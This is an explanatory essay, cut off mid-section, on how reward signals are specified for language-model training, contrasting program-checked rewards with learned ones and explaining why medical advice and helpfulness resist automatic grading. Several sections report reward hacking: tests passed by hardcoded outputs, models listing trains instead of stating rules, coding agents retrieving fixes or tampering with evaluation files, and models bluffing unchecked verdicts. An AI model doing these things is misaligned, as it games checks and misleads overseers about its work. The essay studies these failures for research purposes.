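# Reward specification for tasks without computable ground truth, with helpfulness and medical advice as the main cases

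## What is a reward signal, and when can a program compute it?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. Reward specification means deciding what that number should be. Developers of large language models (neural networks that write text one token, or word fragment, at a time) apply reinforcement learning after a model has learned to predict text and imitate sample answers. If the task is to add numbers, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. Nobody has such a program for a question about a rash or a request for help with an awkward email, so developers usually train a second model to score the answers.

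### The training loop and its two objectives

In each round, the model in training samples an answer to a prompt. Researchers call this model the policy because it acts as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability. The answer gets a reward, and an update slightly adjusts the network's weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. A run on checkable questions can reuse the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times, according to Lambert's online textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*.

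In the simplest setup, the model receives a single reward when its answer is complete. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write this as a reward of zero at every token except the last. The training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes it as checking the final result and not the steps that led there. A page of careful reasoning that ends in a wrong number therefore gets the same reward as a page of nonsense, and the reward doesn't show where the reasoning failed. However, nobody has to write a good solution for the model to copy, as long as somebody can recognise one.

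In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is the output of a preference reward model, a network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the objective in essentially this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

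Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r(x,y)$ the learned score and $\pi$ the policy. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the policy's answer probabilities equal those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and grows as they diverge; $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. The penalty is needed because the score is only an estimate of quality. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, uses it to limit overoptimisation, which means continuing to train after higher scores stop corresponding to better answers.

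Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, keeps the formula and puts a program where the reward model was. In place of $r(x,y)$ stands

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer extracted from } y \text{ matches the reference answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the reference answer is one that somebody stored with the prompt in advance. (The Tulu team actually paid 10 for a right answer, which only changes the weight of the reward against the penalty.)

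The two objectives have nearly the same formula but behave differently. For any reward, the policy that maximises the formula gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. When the reward is 0 or 1, this multiplies the starting probability of every right answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales the total to one. With $\beta=0.5$, a model that starts out right 20% of the time ends up right about 65% of the time. The right answers keep their relative odds, so an elegant derivation gains no advantage over a clumsy one. A learned score takes a different value for nearly every answer, so training on it can favour the clearer of two correct explanations. It will also favour the one with the more flattering opening if the reward model scores flattery highly. Real training runs move the model towards this ideal policy but don't reach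 it.

The program that computes the reward is often quite crude. In Lambert's example, the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20. The model puts its final answer in a box (a convention from mathematical typesetting), a text search extracts the contents, and the reward is 1 if they equal 77. For code, the program runs the submitted function on test inputs and compares the outputs. Lambert also includes the task of explaining opportunity cost, for which the program has no final answer to extract and no stored value to use for comparison.

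A reward also needs something to stand against. Full marks on a question that the model always gets right are no reason to change anything. The older algorithm in wide use, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the usual reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network. The policy writes $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm measures each reward against the group's own average:

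$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ determines whether the update makes answer $i$ more or less likely, and how strongly. The Chinese company DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers to train its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

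### Computable ground truth

A task has computable ground truth when there is a fact about which answers are right and a program can establish that fact during training with little time and compute. Each check must be efficient because training can require millions of them. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of R1 that learned from program checks alone, for 10,400 steps on 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers in total. A person who needed one minute per answer would take roughly 44 working years to grade them.

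Sometimes there is no fact for a program to check. Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to name a single correct response for qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity. The people OpenAI hired to compare answers for InstructGPT had passed a screening test and worked from shared instructions, but they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. In other cases a right answer exists but depends on who is asking. For example, the answer to "Can I take ibuprofen?" is different for someone with a stomach ulcer, and the user may not mention the ulcer in the prompt.

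Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates these two cases formally. Let $R^*$ be the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves. What remains splits in two:

$$1-R^*=\delta_r+\delta_u$$

More context for the model would close the gap $\delta_r$, but no added context would close $\delta_u$, because it reflects taste or circumstance with no fixed value. Arithmetic and formal proofs have neither gap. Majumdar classifies medical diagnosis as having only $\delta_r$, since more tests can help, and creative writing and open-ended advice as having $\delta_u$. Patients usually ask for both a diagnosis and advice about what to do. The scheme also ignores what it would take to close $\delta_r$, so a diagnosis that only an autopsy could settle would still count as verifiable in principle.

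A task can also lack a practical reward signal because its results are too hard to check. The outcome may come too late. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) points out that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Checking may also take more effort than the task itself, as when somebody has to verify every statement in an essay. In other cases, people can recognise a quality but haven't managed to write down criteria for it. The essay *benchmarking real work* gives strategy documents and exploratory research as examples of tasks that are hard to grade, whether by automated checklist or by people.

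Tasks can be hard to verify for different reasons, and the essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that grouping them all under that one label is like sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. The differences matter in practice because money or a faster test can fix a check that is expensive or slow, but neither will make people agree about what makes a poem good.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a practical version of these distinctions. A program computed the reward when rules could check the answer. If a question had a right answer that could be worded in many ways, a learned model compared the response with a reference answer. For tasks with no definitive right answer, such as creative writing, the learned model was given only the question and the response.

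### Four prompts on Wei's scale

Wei's essay proposes a "verifier's law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and many solutions to the same problem are easy to rank by quality.

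A user might ask a model to integrate $x e^x$, write a function that sorts a list of numbers, say whether a tight feeling in the chest since this morning is anything to worry about, or write a letter to a neighbour whose husband has died.

| Property | Integral | Sorting function | Chest pain | Letter of condolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed good answer | Yes | Yes | Largely on the diagnosis, less on the best reply | No |
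| Fast check | Yes | Yes | No; it may take an examination and days of follow-up | A stranger can read it in a minute, but the neighbour's reaction is what counts |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Check tracks quality | Closely | Closely, given enough varied test lists | Loosely | Loosely |
| Easy to rank answers | No, right or wrong | Partly, by tests passed or by speed | By doctors, with some disagreement | By readers, according to taste |

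A program can check the integral without a stored answer by differentiating the model's answer and comparing the result with $x e^x$ at a few hundred points. For the sorting function, it can generate thousands of random lists and confirm that each output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. For the chest pain question, the outcome is slow to learn. A less obvious problem is that even a known outcome is weak evidence about the quality of the reply, because many people with a tight chest will be fine even after bad advice, and a few will be very ill even after good advice.

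An answer to the integral can only be scored right or wrong, so the task seems to fall short on the last property. Wei's remedy is to average many right-or-wrong results. Another is to give partial credit, so that a response that meets two of three requirements can earn two thirds instead of nothing. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) starts from the observation that right-or-wrong scoring is too coarse for such cases.

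Wei offers the law as a rule of thumb, partly on the grounds that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and have so far been solved. But tasks that are hard to grade seldom become benchmarks, a selection effect that *benchmarking real work* describes at length. The record of solved benchmarks is therefore good evidence about the left half of the table but weak evidence about the right half. Wei also argues that quick, plentiful and accurate rewards allow many updates, each carrying a lot of information, and this argument from mechanism seems stronger to me.

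Liu and colleagues conclude that RLHF remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks. The table makes that plausible, but it does not follow from the definitions alone. Experiments would have to test whether skill that a model learns from checkable prompts carries over to the others, and whether a general language model working through a written checklist can replace a preference reward model.

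### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Every reward discussed so far, including program checks, is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. In Lambert's coding example, the task is to write a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number, and the tests check that inputs 0, 1 and 10 return 0, 1 and 55. A function that stores those three outputs and returns zero for every other input passes all the tests and earns the full reward, even though it cannot compute Fibonacci numbers. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what people want.

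The general version is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is usually worded to say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the Fibonacci case, passing three tests is decent evidence before training that a function works, because a model that has learned from ordinary code rarely writes the cheat. Training then raises the probability of everything that passes, including the cheat. Liu and colleagues describe the same effect for learned rewards. If the score is true quality plus some error, searching for the highest score tends to find answers where the error is large and positive. A reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead badly, since what matters is its accuracy on the unusual answers that training finds.

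When a program checker is wrong, its author can repair it fairly directly by adding tests. The errors in a learned score are encoded in millions of weights, and nobody can list them.

### Degrees of checkability

How easily a task can be checked depends partly on what people prepare in advance. An answer key reduces an hour of grading a competition problem to comparing two numbers, and a good set of tests makes a program similarly quick to check. Wei calls this front-loading, where someone does the laborious part once and every later check takes little work.

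The checks people can build, though, are often reliable in only one direction. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies checks that can reliably reject an answer but cannot certify that one is correct. Its main example is the few public tests supplied with a programming problem. A program that fails one of these tests is certainly wrong, but a program that passes may be wrong too. Of the programs from Qwen3-4B, a small model, that passed, 21% were wrong on one benchmark, 24% on a second and 65% on a third.

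How far one can trust a pass depends on how often the model writes correct programs, as well as on the tests. On the benchmarks with the best and worst of those figures, the public tests caught nearly the same share of wrong programs, 91% and 88%. But the rates that Xu and colleagues report imply that the model was right about a quarter of the time on the first and about 6% of the time on the second, so on the harder benchmark the small share of wrong programs that passed still outnumbered the right ones.

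A 2026 experiment is also relevant to tasks that seem to have no usable check. A researcher asked twelve language models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on debate as a safety method. In the 2018 experiment, two players take turns uncovering pixels of a handwritten digit. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and a small network that sees only six pixels decides the winner. Each model made three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met.

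The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded pass-or-fail, so the ability seemed to appear all at once. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close, with mistakes such as a missing minus sign that made the players cooperate instead of compete. The earliest attempts were so far off that the list could barely distinguish between them, and in 2023 the task would have seemed a poor candidate for a checkable reward. In GRPO, when all attempts in a group meet zero requirements, their rewards are equal and give training no direction. The same 14 requirements became a usable signal once models wrote partly correct code.

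This is one task with 36 attempts, and the researcher had a published experiment to work from when writing the list. A correct reproduction was well defined from the start, and only the ability of a check to tell the attempts apart changed. Better models could also make checks able to distinguish attempts at other tasks where the goal is clear and the attempts are still poor, but they would not make readers agree about the letter of condolence.

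## What do program-checked rewards prevent, and where do they still fail?

Program checkers are used mostly in mathematics, code and formal proof. Their verdicts are still proxies, and how much harm this does depends on which answers the program misjudges and whether training can lead the model to produce them.

### How a checker reaches its verdict

A checker for mathematics extracts the boxed answer, normalises it and compares it with the reference answer. Normalisation removes characters with no mathematical meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs and stray punctuation. One of the checkers that Xin (2026) examined in *Where the Verifier Fails* tests whether the two strings are identical, then whether the two numbers agree to within one part in 10,000, and finally whether a computer algebra system can show that the expressions are equal. If the model writes "0.50" and the reference answer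 is "1/2", the pair fails the first test and passes the second.

A checker for code runs the program. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, works this way. As Epoch AI describes it, the model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the files). The checker applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the human developers' fix, which should now pass. It also reruns tests that already passed, to catch patches that break something else. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes an automated pipeline that makes training tasks from similar material. The pipeline splits an accepted code change into the fix and its tests, then confirms that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it.

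The model's code runs during the check, so it could interfere with the result, for example by changing the function that reports it. The test runner in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) therefore captures its result-writing function before the generated code starts, and it counts a pass only if an explicit success signal arrives after the tests finish. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own earlier code, runs its tests in a separate container on a copy of the agent's files. The reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. When the task is to make a library faster, the reward is 1 only if the outputs are correct and the speed-up beats that of a reference solution, so code that is fast but wrong gets no reward.

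Formal proof leaves the least room for error. Someone translates the problem into a formal language such as Lean, the model writes a proof in that language, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. However, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, the kernel certifies only the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. If the translator accidentally assumes that some number is both even and odd, anything follows, and a two-line proof of a hard theorem is valid. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, which reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them mechanically proven. The faults included statements with contradictory assumptions and statements that no one could prove.

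### What a program takes out of the reward

A preference reward model learns from answers that an earlier policy wrote. As training moves the new policy away from those answers, the reward model scores text unlike its training data, and its accuracy can fall. A program checker has no training data, so it applies the same comparison to every answer throughout training. Its error rate can still change, because the new policy may write more answers that the comparison gets wrong.

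Style also doesn't affect a program checker's result. Once the text search has extracted 77 from the box, the comparison comes out the same however long the explanation was and whether or not it opened by praising the question. A learned model takes the whole answer as input, so anything in it can change the score. Gupta and Joshi mention language-model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. RLVR doesn't reward length itself, though answers may still grow longer during training if longer working leads to more right answers.

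Checking a short answer also takes very little computation. Xin produced more than 300,000 verdicts on five machines without graphics processors, with a limit of five seconds per verdict. The saving is smaller for coding agents, whose patches may need a long test run in a full copy of the project. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes running these tests as an important bottleneck in training coding agents.

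Program checks stop a policy from earning reward for a wrong answer through persuasive wording, because Python will not evaluate 76 as equal to 77 however well the answer is written. They do not stop all reward hacking, since the Fibonacci function with three stored outputs passed its tests without tricking the compiler. An earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal therefore overstated the protection when it presented RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

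### Right answers that checkers reject

Measuring how often a checker is wrong normally requires someone to establish which answers were right. Xin avoided this by starting from 4,990 known answers and rewriting them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction in another notation. Any rejection of these rewrites is an error. Xin also made some rewrites that did change the answer, to find cases where a checker wrongly accepted them. Four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts on the collection.

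| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | What went wrong with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line of work | 95.2% | Half of the failures were whitespace and punctuation, a third fractions and decimals |
| Three-level comparison (text, number, algebra) | 87.3% | The program crashed or could not read the answer |
| Math-Verify library, default setting | 79.9% | 93% of the failures were whitespace and punctuation |
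| Math-Verify library, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 74% of the failures were whitespace and punctuation |

The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the equivalent pairs. An expression could pass but fail when followed by a full stop. Xin points out that most such failures would be trivial to fix, though people had blamed them on the difficulty of parsing mathematical notation.

Xin constructed the rewrites behind these percentages, and real models do not scatter stray punctuation at the same rate, so a training run would not lose the same share of right answers. Studies of real answers find smaller but substantial losses. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics accept between 86% and 93% of right answers on average, and at least 99% of what they accept is right. On general science questions, where a right answer can take many more forms, they accept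 only 35% to 58% of right answers. In one experiment in the survey, a policy trained with a checker's natural false rejections scored 51.8, and one trained with those rejections corrected scored 54.5.

Tests for code can also reject good work. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* notes that MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, doesn't tell the model what to name the function, so a strict test runner fails a correct function with a different name. OpenAI found a related problem in tests from real software projects. Developers wrote these tests to validate one specific change, so they can reject other valid solutions. The Qwen team found tests that required the output to include a typo from the original code.

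### Wrong answers that checkers accept

Some false positives come from mistakes in the checker's own code. The three-level comparison in Xin's audit treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one once the right answer reached 10,000. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, whose answers are often large.

How much damage an error does depends on whether the policy can learn to cause it. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that pass and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that fail. If the errors are random, a wrong answer earns $\rho^+$ on average and a right answer earns $1-\rho^-$. The difference between the two,

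$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-,$$

is the signal that training has left to work with. With 10% errors in each direction, $J$ is 0.8, and the theory that Gupta and Joshi review predicts slower learning in the same direction. Training can survive a surprising amount of this. When experimenters inverted the rewards on 40% of the questions, the model Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. The tolerance varies between models, though, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the experimenters inverted 30%.

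An error that the policy can trigger at will is far more dangerous. In experiments summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues planted a fault in an arithmetic checker so that it could reward a wrong answer if the word "python" was present. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

Those faults were artificial. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied faults already present in a real set of tests, and committed to the main analysis before collecting the data. Zhang trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 MBPP exercises, with the reward based on either the original MBPP tests (about three per exercise) or the extra tests of MBPP+ (about 105 per exercise). Zhang kept everything else the same and ran each version five times, for 400 steps each time.

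Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but on exercises that neither model had trained on, the model trained with the hardened tests led by only 0.20 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that lead was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable.

Some of the extra reward did go to wrong programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 48% of them were wrong. Many of the others failed because of time limits or defects in the extra tests. The untrained model was already writing the same kinds of wrong program, and their share of the rewards did not grow during training. One partial explanation is how GRPO assigns advantages. When a right program and a wrong one in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update does not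 favor the wrong one. The update reinforces only wrong programs when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass.

This is good evidence that leaky tests did little harm on average in short training runs with small models, which is all Zhang claims. It says less about longer runs. Training raised scores on the unseen MBPP exercises by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so bad rewards had little improvement to reduce. On the 47 unseen exercises whose original tests had known gaps, the hardened version led by 1.6 points, but five exercises accounted for 60% of that lead, and the lead did not replicate cleanly in two other model families.

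A developer who watches only the reward cannot tell whether such errors are accumulating, because the log records a 1 for both an accepted wrong answer and a right answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the observations available during training are in general not enough to detect accepted errors, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing right answers. Their correction adds audits that establish whether answers are correct. In their experiments, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and raised correctness.

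### Listing the trains

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which one easy trick always works. The model reads descriptions of trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and has to write a short general rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, so a good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker applies the rule to the trains and compares the resulting labels with the true ones.

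The model could also just write that train0 goes east. This labels both trains correctly and passes the check, but it isn't a rule, and the prompt explicitly asks for one that captures the pattern in the trains' attributes.

To expose the trick, Helff and colleagues check the same output again on a copy of the puzzle with the objects renamed. The trains are now t1 and t2, and the cars keep their colours. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but the statement about train0 fails because no train has that name now. Any output that passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The test needs no access to the model's weights or reasoning.

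The models trained with RLVR, OpenAI's GPT-5 family and the open model Olmo 3, took the shortcut repeatedly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the researchers class as models without RLVR, never did. Shortcuts were more common on harder puzzles, with 40 cases across all models in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. They also increased with more computation at the time of answering. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some of the lists were written in the form of a rule. In one case, GPT-5's condition was that the train contain one of several individually named cars.

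This comparison cannot establish the cause, because finished models differ in many ways besides RLVR. Helff and colleagues came much closer with a second experiment, in which they trained two copies of the same base model with Olmo 3's procedure and changed only the checker. Under the original check, a gap between the original and renamed scores opened midway through training and kept widening. When the reward came from the renamed puzzle, the gap stayed near zero.

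In this experiment, which covers only one type of puzzle, a policy that learns to list trains can use the same trick on every puzzle. By contrast, the wrong programs that passed the MBPP tests in Zhang's study had little in common. On the exercise whose tests let the most wrong programs through, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another. This difference fits the main conclusion of Gupta and Joshi's survey, that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

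### Coding agents and the people who maintain the code

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and sometimes searches the web before it submits a patch, which gives it many more ways to pass without solving the problem. The Qwen team reviewed records of its own agents in training. The agents retrieved an existing solution in about 4% of attempts, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. They tampered with the evaluation files in 8% of attempts, but only 41% of those passed. The team had already closed many of the loopholes in the environment itself.

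It then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and lowers the reward when it finds suspicious steps, such as looking up the original fix. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The total is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no suspicious steps | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious steps | 28.6% | 0.6% |
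| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The improvement in clean passes is large, even though a count of all passes would suggest that the monitor had made the model worse. The result calls for some caution because the same monitor shaped the training and decided which passes counted as clean. A policy can avoid penalties by giving up shortcuts or by finding shortcuts that the monitor misses. The team tries to limit missed shortcuts by having another agent search recent attempts for new ones throughout training.

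*The Verification Horizon* concludes from results like these that no fixed reward function can remain effective as the policy grows more capable. Its argument starts from the premise that a reward must be practical to use at scale, reflect what the user really wants, and hold up under optimisation. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too slow.

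The evidence supports this for agents with access to files and the internet, but it seems too strong as a law about all rewards. The paper appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every program whether that program behaves as intended. But we can require a policy to supply a proof about the one program it has written, and a kernel can check that proof however capable the policy becomes. The paper's other argument is more persuasive. People often cannot say everything they want from software until they see a version that gets it wrong, and a proof cannot cover requirements they have not stated.

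Software maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, would reject many AI-written patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench reviewed 296 AI-written patches, along with human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They approved only 68% of the human patches, which shows that expert judgement is noisy. Even after an adjustment for this noise, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the bug.

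The result shows that a pass was weak evidence of an acceptable patch. It does not show that the models were incapable of writing one, because the agents had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after a reviewer's comments. The patches also came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing

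Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing the answer to a question. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing would still earn more on average if the chance were 1%.

Suppose a GRPO group of 16 attempts at one question contains two right guesses, eight wrong guesses and six admissions of ignorance. The average reward is 0.125. Each right guess gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each wrong guess or admission gets about −0.38. The update therefore discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer, though few people would consider the two equally bad if the question were about a drug dose.

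An obvious remedy is to reward the model for admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.3, a guess with a 20% chance of success is worth less than admitting ignorance. Subtracting points for wrong answers has a similar effect. With a penalty of 0.5, a guess breaks even when the chance of being right is one third. But a program that can confirm a right answer cannot confirm that the model really did not know, so the model can earn the 0.3 by saying "I don't know" to any question.

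Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when training goes wrong under rewards of this kind. Let $b$ be the payment for a verdict that nobody checks, $r$ the payment for an answer that a checker confirms, and $p$ the probability that an attempt at such an answer succeeds. An attempt earns $pr$ on average, so as a first approximation training should favour attempts when

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

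and the unchecked verdict when the ratio is below 1. On school mathematics, where the small model in their experiment got about 70% of its answers right, paying more than $0.7r$ for "I don't know" should teach it to stop answering questions that it could have solved.

The same calculation applies to bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model could call it buggy and give an input on which it fails, which a program can confirm by running the function. It could also call the function correct, which no set of tests can prove. To imitate bugs that tests miss, the experiment rewarded every "correct" verdict without checking it, so a model that bluffed by calling a buggy function correct always got the reward. Before training, one of the models found a valid counterexample in about 74% of its attempts, so if both verdicts had the same reward, bluffing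 would get more reward on average than searching for a counterexample.

Across seven conditions covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model abandoning the checked answer. When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. At a ratio of 0.95 on one set of logic puzzles, all four runs with a real checker drifted towards bluffing and then recovered, and by the end the model gave the honest verdict 68% to 85% of the time. In a control, the reward for an attempt was random but had the same average at the start. Every control run collapsed, because getting better at the puzzles brought no extra reward.

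Rewarding the checked answer much more creates a different problem. At a reward ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model has improved. On a harder set of puzzles, this kept the model at least 67% honest at a reward level that, when used from the start of training, had reduced honesty to between 4% and 15%.

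The models were small, and the researchers designed the rewards to bring out the effect. On one set of puzzles, after a model had stopped giving the honest verdict, a simple classifier could still recover the true answer from its internal activations, which suggests that the bluffing was not simple confusion.

### A correct proof and an understood one

Even a checker that makes no errors can reward something other than what people value. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI systems can now solve major open problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

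Solving famous problems was a good proxy because, for human mathematicians, a solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Others then spent years simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could damage this process. That would be a case of Goodhart's law even if every verdict were correct.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that mathematics cannot operate as a service that takes questions and returns answers, because people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know.

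Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts, he argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians may need to work together to interpret an AI system's output, and he doesn't see that as necessarily a flaw.

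Nguyen may well be right that understanding can come afterwards. But the Lean kernel accepts a valid proof whether it opens up a field or nobody can follow it, so a reward based only on that check cannot favour the first kind. Favouring it would require a person to judge how illuminating a proof is, because nobody has a program that can.

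## Why can no program grade helpfulness or medical advice?

A program can at least establish that a proof is valid, but for most health questions it can't even establish that an answer is correct. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in May 2025, includes a question from someone who has found a 70-year-old neighbour unresponsive but breathing. A program grading the answers would have to account for how people write, what the user left out, and what happens to the neighbour afterwards.

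### A grading program for one emergency

The obvious first attempt is a program that searches for an instruction to call an ambulance. It gives a reward of 1 to any answer that contains a phrase from a list, such as "call 911", "call 999" or "emergency services". It accepts "there is no need to call 999 unless she is still like this in an hour" and rejects "ring for an ambulance straight away". Its author can add "ambulance" to the list and a rule about negation, but the program will then reject "do not wait to call 999". The mathematics checkers that Xin audited made similar errors, but unlike the ways to write one half, the ways to tell someone to get help are unlimited.

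A program could instead count the words that an answer shares with a doctor's stored answer. But changing "start chest compressions if she stops breathing" to "unless she stops breathing" reverses the advice and barely alters the count. Good answers to this question can also have little in common. One might give three short instructions and stop, because the emergency dispatcher will take over by phone. Another might explain how to roll an unconscious person onto one side and keep the airway open.

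The order of the statements also matters. An answer that opens with four paragraphs on the causes of unconsciousness and ends with the ambulance may contain only true and relevant statements, yet delay the neighbour by several minutes. A rule that the answer must say to call an ambulance in its first thirty words would reject this answer, but it would also reject one that sensibly starts by explaining how to check that the breathing is normal.

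That check matters because the user hasn't said what the breathing is like. Occasional gasps can signal cardiac arrest, which needs chest compressions, while someone who is breathing regularly usually belongs in the recovery position. The user also hasn't said whether the neighbour fell, has diabetes or takes opioid painkillers. A good answer covers the most likely possibilities or asks about them, but each question delays the call.

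Some of the advice carries risks of its own. Rolling the neighbour over protects the airway but could worsen a neck injury from a fall. A program can consistently subtract three points for one mistake and eight for another, but choosing those numbers is a medical judgement, and no table lists them. Whoever chooses them also can't check them against results, because OpenAI never learns what happened to the neighbour after the chat ends.

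A language model acting as judge would solve part of this. It can treat "ring for an ambulance" and "call 999" as equivalent, and it can usually detect when an answer has buried the urgent step. But neither the model nor a panel of cardiologists reading the conversation a week later could determine whether the neighbour was gasping, and better reading would not provide an agreed way to weigh the risks.

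### The same request from two people

Everyday requests have this problem too. Suppose someone pastes in a cover letter and asks a model to make it better. A program can count the spelling mistakes and, if the user asked for fewer than 300 words, check the length. But one person who sends this request wants only the typos fixed, while another wants a new letter.

A reward function $r(x,y)$ receives only the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$. If the value of an answer, $q$, also depends on what the user wants, $u$, then the best that any such function can do is return an average over the people who might have sent the prompt:

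$$r^*(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[q(x,y,u)\mid x\big]$$

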